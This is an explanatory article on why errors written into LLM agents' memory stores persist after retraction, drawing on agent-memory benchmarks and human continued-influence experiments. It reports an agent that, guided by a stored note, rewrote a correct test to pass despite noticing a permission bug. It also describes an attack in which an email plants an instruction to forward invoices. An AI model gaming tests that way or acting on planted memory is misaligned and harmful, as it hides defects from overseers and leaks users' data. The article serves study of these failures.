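# Why errors written into agent memory are hard to retract later

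## How does an agent's memory work, and what would it mean to retract something from it?

A language model's answer depends on its weights, which are the parameters set by training, and its context, which is the text it reads while producing the answer. The context disappears when a session ends, so by default an agent (a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and acting on what it finds) starts every session with no record of the last one. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that on Monday retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. To prevent this, developers give agents a memory store, which is text or records kept outside the model from session to session. One item in the store, such as a fact, a lesson or a record of a past task, is called an entry.

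When a user, an engineer or the agent itself notices that an entry is wrong and tries to withdraw it, the agent's behaviour may not change. Whether it does depends largely on what has happened to the entry since the agent wrote it.

### Writing, maintaining and retrieving

Du treats memory as a loop in which an agent writes entries, manages them and reads them back. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls much the same steps formation, evolution and retrieval. The agent writes entries from the raw products of a session (tool outputs, partial plans, its own judgment of how the task went). It manages them by merging duplicates, settling conflicts and discarding some entries. It then retrieves entries for the current task, usually by their similarity to the request, and puts them into the context.

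These steps feed one another. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describe the cycle with two equations, which in slightly changed notation are:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t = W(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

M_t is the store after session t, and x_t is the user's request. Retrieval, ρ, brings the entries c_t from the store into the context. The write step, W, then updates the store using τ_t, the record of the whole session, which contains the request, actions, observations and final response. Because each session uses the store left by earlier sessions and then updates it, a wrong entry can affect entries the agent writes later. This is why Du warns that a single bad write can pollute a store for many steps.

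In Claude Code, a coding agent, the store is a folder of plain text files for each project. According to Anthropic, its developer, the agent decides what would be useful in a future conversation and writes it down. The first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file, whichever is less, enter the context at the start of every conversation, and the agent opens more detailed files when it needs them. The files stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

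Other systems have a model write memory entries from the conversation automatically. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system shows the model the new messages together with older entries it has retrieved, and the model writes new entries from both. In one of the paper's runs, a model wrote 967 entries from 2,795 turns of conversation. An entry that a model writes from other entries is a derived entry. It may be a summary or a general rule. In an example of Du's, three separate corrections of a date format become "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". Some systems also compress records of past tasks into reusable procedures, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one error there can cause a cascade of failures.

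### An invented example: the import limit

Suppose an agent has to load an 80 MB file into a company's staging database, the copy where engineers test changes. The import fails with the message "import rejected". The cause is an expired credential, but the agent blames the file's size because a 48 MB file loaded the day before. It writes the entry "the staging database rejects imports over 50 MB" to its memory. That night a scheduled job renews the credential. In the morning the agent retrieves its entry and splits the file in two, and both halves load.

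At the end of the week the agent summarises the project, and the summary repeats the limit. Later, while tidying its memory, the agent combines the entry with a few successful imports into a rule, "always split imports". Every split import after that is logged as a success, and after a month there are thirty such logs. Then an engineer reads the database's own records, finds the expired credential, and confirms that there was never a limit by loading a 200 MB file in one piece.

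Retracting the original entry is easy, and a search for "50 MB" will turn up the summary. That search will miss the rule, which contains neither the number nor the name of the database. The logs are accurate, since the agent did split those files and they did load.

Real agents write rules like this one. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent running on the model Opus 4.7 repaired ten outdated tests and then left itself a note to fix the test rather than the read-only code. Later, a correct test failed because a permission check was broken. With the note, the agent rewrote the test to expect that an unknown role could delete data, although it had noticed the bug. Without memory, it left the test failing and reported the bug. The ten repairs were sound, but the agent was wrong to turn them into a general rule.

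### Where a claim can sit

An agent can hold a claim in its context, its memory store or its weights, and retracting the claim from one does not necessarily retract it from the others.

The context is the shortest-lived part of an agent's memory. Once retrieval has copied an entry into it, though, editing the store does not change that copy, which remains until the session ends.

Most retractions take place in the memory store, which is often several separate stores. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove a detail to look in the memory summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. A store can also hold material that no user sees. Hu and colleagues classify "latent" memory, the internal states that a model has computed and kept for reuse,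 as a separate form of memory. *PLACEMEM* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that stores an outdated refund policy and later receives the right one. The system replaces the stored sentence, but it usually has no record of which summaries, graph links and cached computations it built from the old policy.

The weights normally stay fixed while an agent works, so neither writing a false entry to memory nor deleting it changes them. A claim can still reach the weights through later training. OpenAI, for example, may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns that setting off. In the import example, a model trained on many engineers' forums probably already has the advice to split large uploads in its weights, so it may split a file without ever having seen the entry.

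### Four kinds of bad entry

The import limit was **false when written**. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents accumulate hallucinated facts as well as obsolete ones, and proposes a check at the write step that admits a candidate entry, uses it to update an old one, or rejects it. Mem0, a widely used memory layer, has partly moved in the other direction. Its *Platform* migration guide explains that the old system often ignored statements from the agent, whereas the new one stores them with equal weight. This helps preserve statements like "I've booked your flight for March 3rd", but it would also give the agent's guess about the database the same standing as something a user had told it.

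A **stale** entry was true when written but no longer is. Suppose the database really had a 50 MB limit and an administrator lifted it in May. The old entry would still match every request about imports. *TEPA* (2026) observes that similarity to the request is a weak guide to whether newer information has replaced an entry.

Logicians treat these two cases differently. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (2009), a chapter by Katsuno and Mendelzon, distinguishes between updating, when the world has changed, and revising, when the world is the same but the old belief was mistaken. If the administrator lifted a real limit in May, the agent was right to split files in April, and the April records need no correction. If the limit never existed, anything the agent concluded from it in April is also suspect.

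An entry can also be **true but rest on a premise that has failed**. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a software library and records that it passed. The library passed because a model it uses passed, and the model passed because the key that signed it was valid. Weeks later, a security notice revokes the key. The record of the check is still accurate, but the library would now fail, and the notice mentions only the key. *TRACE* (2026) separates this implicit invalidation from explicit revocation because finding it requires inference. A traveller's change of destination can invalidate a recommendation based on the old one, while a later conversation about trains does not affect the itinerary.

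Finally, an attacker may have **planted** the entry. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical email that presents an attacker's instruction to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address as the user's preference. An agent that stores this "preference" may leak all later invoices, whereas an agent without memory might leak only one.

Different safeguards catch different kinds of error. Provenance, a record of where an entry came from and what it is based on, can expose a planted entry. Claude Code stamps its memory files with the time of writing, which helps somewhat against stale entries. Neither safeguard would catch the import limit entry on the day after the failure, because the agent had written it itself, recently and in good faith.

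### Four kinds of retraction

Retraction covers any act that aims to end an entry's influence. For the import limit, the options look like this:

| Retraction | What the store holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Adding a correction | The old claim, and a new entry: "there is no 50 MB limit; the credential had expired" |
| Overwriting | One entry, in the old one's place: "the import failed because the credential had expired" |
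| Deleting | Nothing in place of the original entry |
| Marking as invalid | The old claim with a mark or an end date, often beside a replacement |

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems by loading each with a policy and its replacement. Graphiti kept the old policy and marked it with validity timestamps. Zep, which shares Graphiti's engine, also marked it but did not pass the mark on to the application. In some scenarios langmem overwrote the old text, and in others it did not. Cognee discarded its material and rebuilt the store. Mem0 kept an expiry marker if the testers wrote one, but when given plain contradicting prose, it added the new fact without retiring the old one, although its published design had specified deletion. A developer who asks for a retraction may therefore get a different kind from the one the documentation describes.

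Mem0 only adds to memory, according to its current guide. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both facts stay, with their dates, and retrieval is supposed to rank the current one higher. Zep takes a similar approach by marking facts as invalidated. Its *Facts* page lists four timestamps for each fact: when it became true in the world, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it and when Zep marked it as invalidated. According to the page, the validity dates do not establish that the fact is true.

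This vocabulary suits stale entries better than false ones. The import limit was never valid, so any end date the system records implies that the limit was real until then. An agent reading the entry could reasonably conclude that it had needed to split its imports in the first month.

There are still good reasons to keep the history. *TEPA* moves contradicted entries into an archive, where they remain available for audit and can return to use later. Deleting an entry outright leaves no record that it was wrong, so the next time a credential expires in the middle of a large import, the agent could blame the file size again.

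Each of these acts applies directly to only one entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) notes that removing one belief may require changes to others, for instance to keep the whole consistent. In the import example, those others are the summary and the rule, which someone or something has to find.

### Measuring what survives

Whether a retraction worked has to be judged by what the agent does afterward. Inspecting the memory store isn't enough, and neither is asking the agent whether it knows of the correction. People can remember a retraction and still reason from the retracted claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

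Let U be the rate at which an agent relies on a claim that has been left standing, R the rate after retraction, and N the rate for an agent that never met the claim. Surviving influence is then

r = (R − N) / (U − N).

The denominator is the claim's whole effect, and the numerator is the effect that remains after the retraction. At r = 0, the agent behaves as it would have without the claim, and at r = 1, the retraction has had no effect. A value above 1 would mean the retraction had strengthened the claim. A negative value would mean the agent had overcorrected, for example by refusing to split files that any other agent would split.

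Suppose an engineer gives the agent ten large imports in each condition and counts how often it splits the file. The agent splits it 6 times in 10 while the claim stands, 3 times in 10 after the retraction, and once in 10 if it never saw the claim. Then r = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4, so two fifths of the claim's effect remains. With only ten runs per condition, one more split file after the retraction would move r from 0.4 to 0.6, and when U is close to N the measure becomes too unstable to use.

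The never-exposed control, N, is easy to leave out. Without it, the engineer would see splitting fall from 6 files in 10 to 3 in 10 and report that half the claim's influence had survived. If agents that had never met the claim also split 3 files in 10, because of general advice in their weights, none of its influence would have survived. *Memory as a cache* (2026) reports an experiment with this pattern. Small models had to copy rare items from earlier in a text, and deleting every stored block that held the evidence cut their accuracy from about 0.60 to about 0.36. The same models scored 0.365 with no memory of any block except the current one, so the deletion had removed all the influence there was to remove. In other cases the control is zero. In *The Memory Trap*, an agent without memory left a correct fraud-check test alone in all 12 sessions, while each of six notes from earlier repairs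 led it to rewrite the test.

A fair control differs from the other conditions only in the claim. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) creates its control by running each history twice. In one run, the agent receives a secret, the system consolidates its memory, and the testers delete the source. The other run replaces the secret with a neutral message and follows the same steps. Saleh and colleagues report the difference between the two, R − N in the notation above. They add that calculating the surviving fraction would also require an agent that had kept the record, which is the role of U.

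The timing of the retraction also matters. If an engineer withdraws the import limit a minute after the agent writes it, the test covers only one entry. A month later, the retraction has to deal with the summary, the rule and thirty logs, so the value of r measured after a minute can't be used to estimate r after a month.

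## What happens in people when a claim is retracted?

Most experiments on retraction in people are based on one fictional story about a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow wrote the first version in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert adapted it for a 1994 paper whose design many later researchers have used.

### The warehouse fire

In *I know It's false*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe rerunning the 1994 experiment with a translation of the original text. A participant reads, in order, 15 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, perhaps caused by a short circuit in a closet. In the sixth message, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages describe thick, oily smoke, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. In the thirteenth message, the investigator writes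 again to say that the closet had been empty before the fire.

A comparison group reads almost the same text, but learns in the sixth message that the closet was empty and in the thirteenth that the firefighters have left hospital. These readers never read about the paint and gas.

Everyone then answers factual questions, such as what business the firm was in, and inference questions, which the text doesn't answer. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) gives examples of inference questions from an earlier version, none of which mention the closet: what could have caused the explosions, why the fire was so intense, and why an insurer might refuse a claim.

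In the 1994 experiment, both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the readers who had read the claim and its retraction referred to the paint and gas far more often. The two groups' averages differed by about one and a half standard deviations (d = 1.52).

*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reports counts from a similar experiment with 61 students. Students who read the claim without a retraction drew an average of 3.88 inferences from the paint and gas. Those who also read the retraction drew 3.40, although 80% of them recalled it. Another group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, which could hardly have started the fire, and drew 1.13. If that group can stand in for people who never read the claim, surviving influence (the share of the claim's effect that remains after retraction) is (3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 −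 1.13), or about 0.83.

When the experimenters asked what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of the 61 students blamed the paint and gas, though 65% had referred to them at some point without disputing them. Asking only the direct question would have missed most of the effect.

### How large is the effect?

The influence of a retracted claim is probably smaller than it appeared in the 1994 study. Laurent and colleagues tested 44 French speakers online, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six inference questions. Participants who had read the retracted claim gave 21.7 of their 60 points to the paint-and-gas answers, compared with 15.8 in the comparison group. The difference is a d of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29), less than half the 1994 effect. The comparison group scored about what people would if they spread their points evenly, so a score well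 above zero is not evidence of influence here.

The average effect across studies is smaller still. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely remove a claim's effect. The remaining effect was a correlation of only 0.05 (p = .045). For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a d of about 0.1, a fifteenth of the 1994 figure.

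I would not put much weight on the average, because the studies behind it differ so much. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction was delayed. Simmons (2025) argues in *Meaningless Means #4* that nobody should take meta-analytic averages at face value, partly because they nearly always include badly designed studies.

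Researchers also disagree about whether corrections work at all in some fields. Walter and Murphy, in *How to Unring the Bell*, found that corrections had a moderate influence on belief in misinformation overall, with more success in health than in politics or marketing. Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis found that attempts to debunk science misinformation were on average unsuccessful, and in 2025 they defended it against a critique by Butler and colleagues. These disputes concern how far a correction moves belief, but even a correction that moves belief a long way can leave some of the misinformation's influence in place.

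### Why people keep using the claim

One possible reason a retracted claim still influences people is that they don't revisit the conclusions they have already drawn from it. A reader who attributed the explosions to gas cylinders might accept the retraction but never reconsider what caused the explosions.

In their 1992 experiment, Johnson and Seifert tested this on 64 students by varying when the retraction appeared. Some students read it directly after the claim, when they had had little chance to draw conclusions from the claim, and others read it several messages later. Both groups later drew about the same number of inferences from the paint and gas, and more than students who had never read the claim. Unrevised conclusions therefore can't fully explain the claim's continued influence, because people also draw new conclusions from a claim after learning that it is false.

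Psychologists have two main explanations for this. The retrieval explanation is that the claim and its correction both stay in memory and compete. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while recalling that the closet was empty takes effort and sometimes fails. The causal-model explanation is that a reader builds a mental model of the event, in which the paint and gas account for the smoke, the fumes and the explosions. Removing the paint and gas leaves those events unexplained, and people may prefer a complete but wrong model to a correct one with a gap.

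The result for the shop across the street supports the causal model. Of the students who read about the shop, 80% could say that it sold paint and gas, but they rarely used this to explain the fire. Being easy to remember was not enough for a claim to affect their reasoning, and it also had to explain part of what happened.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, found evidence that people use a retracted claim even when they never had a chance to build a model around it. In two online experiments with 323 people in all, one group read about the paint and gas only in the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" them had been empty. These readers used the claim about as often as readers who had seen it earlier and then read a correction. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that when people search memory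 for possible causes, they recall the paint and gas but not that these were ruled out.

Laurent and colleagues object that equal scores could also mean that the correction had worked, since some people might mention paint and gas without having read about them. The experiment had no group that could settle this. The correction also links the paint to the closet where the fire began, which the mention of the shop does not, so even readers who learned of the paint from the correction could have briefly treated it as a cause.

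Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, tried to interfere with the model directly by having people change rooms between the claim and the retraction. People find it harder to recall what they learned in one room after they walk into another, so the move should have made it harder to fit the two together and strengthened the effect. With 112 students in real rooms, the move made no difference. In a second experiment with virtual rooms, it reduced reliance on the claim. That result fits the retrieval explanation better, if the move made the retraction easier to recall relative to the claim.

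Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. They asked people about their situation models along the way, whereas earlier researchers had inferred what the models contained from people's final answers.

The study's 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in the river. A source blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another source later retracted this. After each of these statements, participants answered nine questions about the situation, such as how risky the water would be to drink. After 45 minutes of unrelated tasks, they rated how much they agreed with the original claim and with conclusions that followed from it.

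Each source was either a reliable journalist or an unreliable blogger. Half the participants learned which before reading the statement, and the other half learned it only after reading the statement and answering questions about it. When people knew in advance, a credible accuser increased their final agreement with the claim (a standardised effect of 0.35) and a credible retractor reduced it (−0.32). When they found out afterwards, the effects were 0.03 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. If the effect arose purely at retrieval, the late information should have made some difference, because people had it well before they gave their final ratings. It made no detectable difference, so the effect depended on how people understood the situation as they read.

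This favours the causal model over a pure retrieval explanation, and I think it is the best evidence on either side. But among people who knew the sources in advance, the model they had built before the retraction still predicted their final ratings about as strongly as the revised model did. Hey and colleagues take this to mean that the retraction produced a new version of the model without overwriting the old one, which people could still retrieve. On that reading, retrieval still plays a part, but whole models compete instead of single statements. Everyone in the experiment read both the claim and the retraction, so the final ratings measure how much people agreed with the claim, not how much of its influence survived.

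### Claims about a person

If the causal model is right, a claim that explains nothing should be easy to withdraw. Impressions of people are a good way to test this, because a list of someone's actions need not be connected the way the events in a fire investigation are.

In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull. One made a damning claim, either that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, that he kicked his dog in the head, or that he cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree. The researchers also added a related detail that the claim would explain, such as a visit to the vet about the dog's head injury.

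When nobody retracted the claim, it made John much less likeable. After a retraction, the claims about the affair and the tree had no detectable effect, and the claim about the dog had a small one. Its surviving influence works out at about 0.2 for likeability and 0.12 for inferences about what John had done, far below the 0.83 from the warehouse. Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments and found no conclusive evidence of continued influence on either measure. They could not rule out a small effect, because the pooled estimate for inferences was 0.25 on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.52.

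The causal model does not explain why the claim about the dog lingered when the others did not. Pilot participants rated how well each added detail explained its accusation. The detail about the missing tree scored highest and the one about the dog's injury lowest, so the claim that lingered had the weakest link to its detail. So the effect does not follow every retraction, and nobody can yet predict very well when it will occur.

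### What weakens the effect

If a retraction leaves a gap in people's account of what happened, giving them another explanation should help. Johnson and Seifert tested this in 1993 with 81 students, some of whom read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums. The table gives the average number of responses of each kind.

| What students read | Inferences from paint and gas | Inferences from arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
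|---|---|---|---|
| The claim, with no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| The claim, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The claim, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, and never the claim | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare denial barely reduced inferences from the paint and gas, although 95% of the students who read it remembered it. When arson was offered as an alternative cause, those inferences fell to within half an inference of the group that had never seen the claim, even though fewer students (75%) recalled the retraction. Remembering a retraction and acting on it seem to be rather separate. In the import example, "there is no 50 MB limit" would be a bare denial, while "the credential had expired" would also supply the missing cause.

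The remedy looks less complete for two reasons. Students who had an alternative still mentioned the paint and gas almost as often as everyone else who had read about them. Also, no group read the signs of arson while the claim still stood, so some of the drop may come from having a second possible cause, with or without a retraction. Connor Desai and Reimers got mixed results when they repeated the comparison online. With open questions, they could not tell whether an alternative worked better than a plain correction. With multiple-choice answers, one statistical test favoured the alternative and another found no significant difference.

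Reminding people of the original claim also helps, although one might expect repeating a falsehood to make it more familiar and so more believable. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eyes of 74 students as they read 12 pairs of short news articles. In one pair, the first article reported that somebody had lit a bushfire deliberately. The second article either left this uncorrected, gave lightning as the cause, or reminded readers of the earlier report, rejected it, and then gave lightning as the cause.

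On a scale from 0 to 1, average reliance on the claim fell from 0.70 with no retraction to 0.55 with the lightning explanation, and to 0.49 when the reminder was added. The reminder had a larger effect on memory, raising the share of answers that mentioned the change of story from 0.32 to 0.53. Both corrected versions gave an alternative cause, so the experiment didn't test a reminder with a retraction that only denied the claim.

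The remaining 0.49 is not all due to misinformation either. Wong and colleagues had no group that was never exposed to the claim, and one of their statements was that the government should spend more on preventing arson, which a person could reasonably support even after a fire caused by lightning.

The eye movements suggest that people keep relying on a retracted claim even when they pay attention to the correction. Readers spent less time on the background details of an article when it contained a correction, apparently to leave more time for the correction. Skilled readers also benefited more from retractions, but working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time, had no reliable effect on how much people relied on the claim. This is some evidence against the idea that people can't hold the claim and its correction in mind together for long enough to reconcile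 them.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, warned people in detail about the continued influence effect before they read anything. The warning reduced their later reliance on the retracted information but did not eliminate it. Forewarnings are probably less effective than rebuttals, which worked better across the studies Walter and Murphy combined. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections succeeded more often when they came from the source of the original claim.

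### When continued reliance is reasonable

A retraction is itself a claim and may be wrong, yet all of this treats any influence left after a retraction as a mistake.

Suppose a reader gives even odds that the closet held paint. An investigator who is right four times in five says it did, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If an equally reliable and independent source then denies it, the odds return to even and the claim should have no remaining influence. If the denial instead comes from an independent source that is right two times in three, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. The usual formula then gives a surviving influence of (0.67 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5), or about 0.56, even though the reader has made no error.

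The wording of a retraction can also leave room for doubt. In the warehouse story, the investigator said only that the *closet* was empty. A student could accept this and still think that gas cylinders elsewhere in the building had exploded, and researchers might still have counted that answer as an inference from the discredited claim.

Hey and colleagues' results partly support this objection. People weighed the credibility of both sources, in the right direction and by similar amounts, but only when they knew it in advance. Those who did not yet know who was speaking treated the claim much as if it had come from the credible journalist. A careful reasoner who learns late that an accusation came from an unreliable blogger should still discount it.

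Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis tested whether doubt is the whole explanation by removing it, in an experiment on retractions published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Participants saw coloured balls drawn from a box and had to judge the colour of one hidden "truth" ball inside it. Some draws were of that ball and some were of "noise" balls, which carried no information about it. The experimenters retracted a draw by telling participants that it had been noise. The experiment involved no unreliable witness and no story that a retraction could leave incomplete.

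The design also allows a comparison between retractions and new evidence of the same strength. Suppose the first draw is yellow. The participant should return to even odds if the experimenter reveals that the draw was noise, and also if the next draw is blue, because the two colours cancel out. Participants changed their beliefs less after the retraction than after the equivalent new draw, and their beliefs did not fully return to where they would have been without the retracted draw. They also took longer over retractions and answered less accurately. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that retractions are harder to process because a person only has to add a new draw to what they already believe, whereas a retraction requires them to work out what the earlier draw contributed and remove it.

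## Does a model that has read the correction still reason from the error?

When an agent acts on a withdrawn claim, the simplest explanation is that it never read the correction, because retrieval returned the old entry and missed the new one. Continued influence in the human sense means relying on a claim even after reading the correction. The students in the warehouse experiments had read that the closet was empty, and most of them remembered it. A fair comparison has to give the model both the old claim and the evidence against it, then test which one its answer relies on.

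That evidence can be an explicit retraction, like the investigator's, or an implicit invalidation, which the reader has to infer from some other fact. Much of the testing on agents uses implicit invalidation. An agent that fails such a test may not have inferred that the claim was invalid, which is a different fault from accepting a retraction and still reasoning from the claim.

### When nothing says the old claim is void

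*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests implicit invalidation in detail, using 400 scenarios in which something a user says puts an earlier statement out of date without contradicting it. A language model drafted the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. In the main example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they have broken a leg playing basketball. The two conversations sit in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments), mostly about other things. The plain models read this history as one long context, so they had no retrieval step that could fail.

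Each scenario has three questions. The direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. The loaded question assumes the old belief, for instance by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The planning question asks for a commute plan for the week and mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

Some of the conflicts concern a single attribute, such as where the user lives. A user who said they lived in Seattle might later mention setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Others are propagated, meaning a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg does with the commute. The table gives the percentage of questions that some of the systems handled correctly. The memory systems LightMem and CUPMEM both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

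| Conflict and question | Gemini-3.1-pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attribute, direct | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Single attribute, loaded | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Single attribute, planning | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Propagated, direct | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
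| Propagated, loaded | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Propagated, planning | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Gemini-3.1-pro scored highest of the nine plain models, at 55.2% overall. On conflicts about a single attribute, it recognised the outdated belief in 92% of cases when asked directly, but resisted only 30% of questions that presupposed the belief. This gap looks much like the one between direct and indirect questions in the warehouse experiments.

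The loaded questions are weaker evidence of continued influence than they seem, though. A model that had never read about the bicycle might also write the maintenance plan, because the question includes the claim that the user rides every day. Chao and colleagues report no scores for models that had read only the newer statement, so a failure could come from the old entry or from deference to the questioner. The planning questions contain no such claim, and Gemini-3.1-pro still failed 29% of those on single attributes and 45% of those on propagated conflicts.

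Some of the inferences the test expects are also shaky. In one propagated conflict, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the model is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could just as well be on holiday in the desert. A model that doesn't make the inference is marked wrong, though it may only be cautious.

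Even so, the drop on propagated conflicts is probably real, since nearly every system showed it. Stating the dependencies may not fix it. *NAQD Env* (2026) tests whether agents withdraw the right items when the links between items are explicit, and across three models they withdrew at most 6% of the items they should have.

Chao and colleagues also looked at attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of the text, in two of the Qwen models. The models drew on both conversations while reading the question, but drew only weakly on the older conversation while reading the newer one. They seem to have weighed the two statements only when asked about them, rather than reconciling them when the second one arrived. Hey and colleagues found signs of the opposite in people, since the effect depended on how readers understood the situation as they read.

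### Settling the conflict at the write step

LightMem was the best of the five existing memory systems in the test, and its records show where the process breaks down. When the newer conversation arrived, LightMem looked up the three most relevant entries in its store. These included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of those old entries needed an update. The rest stayed in the store beside the new ones.

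For direct questions, retrieval returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time. It ranked the old evidence first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence first in 5.2%. Even when the new evidence was retrieved, the system failed 56.1% of the direct questions, 78.6% of the planning questions and 99.0% of the loaded questions. Missed retrieval therefore explains only some of the failures.

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, moves the decision to when new evidence arrives. It extracts possible changes in the user's circumstances from each new conversation and looks for entries they might affect. The search covers the attribute that changed, other attributes that could depend on it, and a few further entries from the rest of the store. A model then decides whether to keep each entry, mark it stale, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown. The system answers only from entries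 that pass this check, and it blocks questions that presuppose a stale one.

This raised the overall score from 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone to 68.0%. Most of the gain came on the direct and loaded questions. On planning questions CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini-3.1-pro with no memory system. Knowing which entries are stale evidently helps a weak model refuse a false premise more than it helps it make a good plan. The prototype also suits the benchmark, because its search follows the same kind of dependency that the propagated conflicts use. However, its designers fixed its list of attributes before the evaluation and built that list separately from the benchmark's list.

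### Old and new facts side by side

A test is closer to explicit correction when the model has a rule for which statement is current. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. They asked 74 questions in two versions, each with four statements to answer from. One version had the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

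Without the outdated fact, both models answered every question correctly. With it, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the larger, newer Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models answered with the outdated value, even though they also had the current fact and an instruction that made clear which one to use.

The facts in this comparison are synthetic, and the outdated values often match the real world while the current ones are invented. In one case the outdated statement correctly attributes *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, and the "current" one attributes it to Thomas Kyd. Knowledge from training can't have caused the errors by itself, because the same models accepted Kyd whenever the old statement was missing. But it may have made the difference when the old statement was there to support it, so the drop might be a different size for facts the model knows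 nothing about, such as the limits of a company's staging database.

In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) used a perfect list of which facts were current to test whether the layout of the facts matters. In the worked example, a model answers "Boston" when its context includes both the user's home in Boston and the user's move to Austin, but "Austin" when the context contains only the move, labeled "current". Over 530 questions, leaving out the outdated facts raised accuracy from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 58.3% to 81.7% for a Claude Sonnet model.

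When Vinayaka added the same headings and bullet points but left nothing out, accuracy barely changed, so tidier formatting does not explain the gain. Correct labels did help. On a subset of 204 questions, GPT-4o-mini gained 15.7 points when it saw every fact, with labels showing which were still valid and the facts reordered to match, and 18.6 points when it saw only the valid ones. Accurately labelling invalid facts can therefore give most of the benefit of deleting them, provided the model sees the labels. This is a concern for Zep, because Shen and colleagues found that it marked old policies as invalid but did not pass the mark on to the application.

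When Vinayaka deliberately corrupted many of the labels, the advantage disappeared, and showing everything without labels worked best. Wrongly dropping a current fact did more harm than wrongly keeping an outdated one. At a 20% error rate, filtering still gained 18.0 points when the errors kept outdated facts, but only 4.7 when they removed current ones.

Dates can also mislead a model. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models an authoritative calendar that listed a meeting in Room B and a stored note that listed it in Room A. Without the note, the models chose the right room at least 98% of the time. A plain outdated note misled the smallest model in 19% of cases and the other three almost never. The researchers then made the note look increasingly current, for instance by dating it later than the calendar entry. When the note looked most current,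 the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed it every time, and the smallest followed it 63% of the time.

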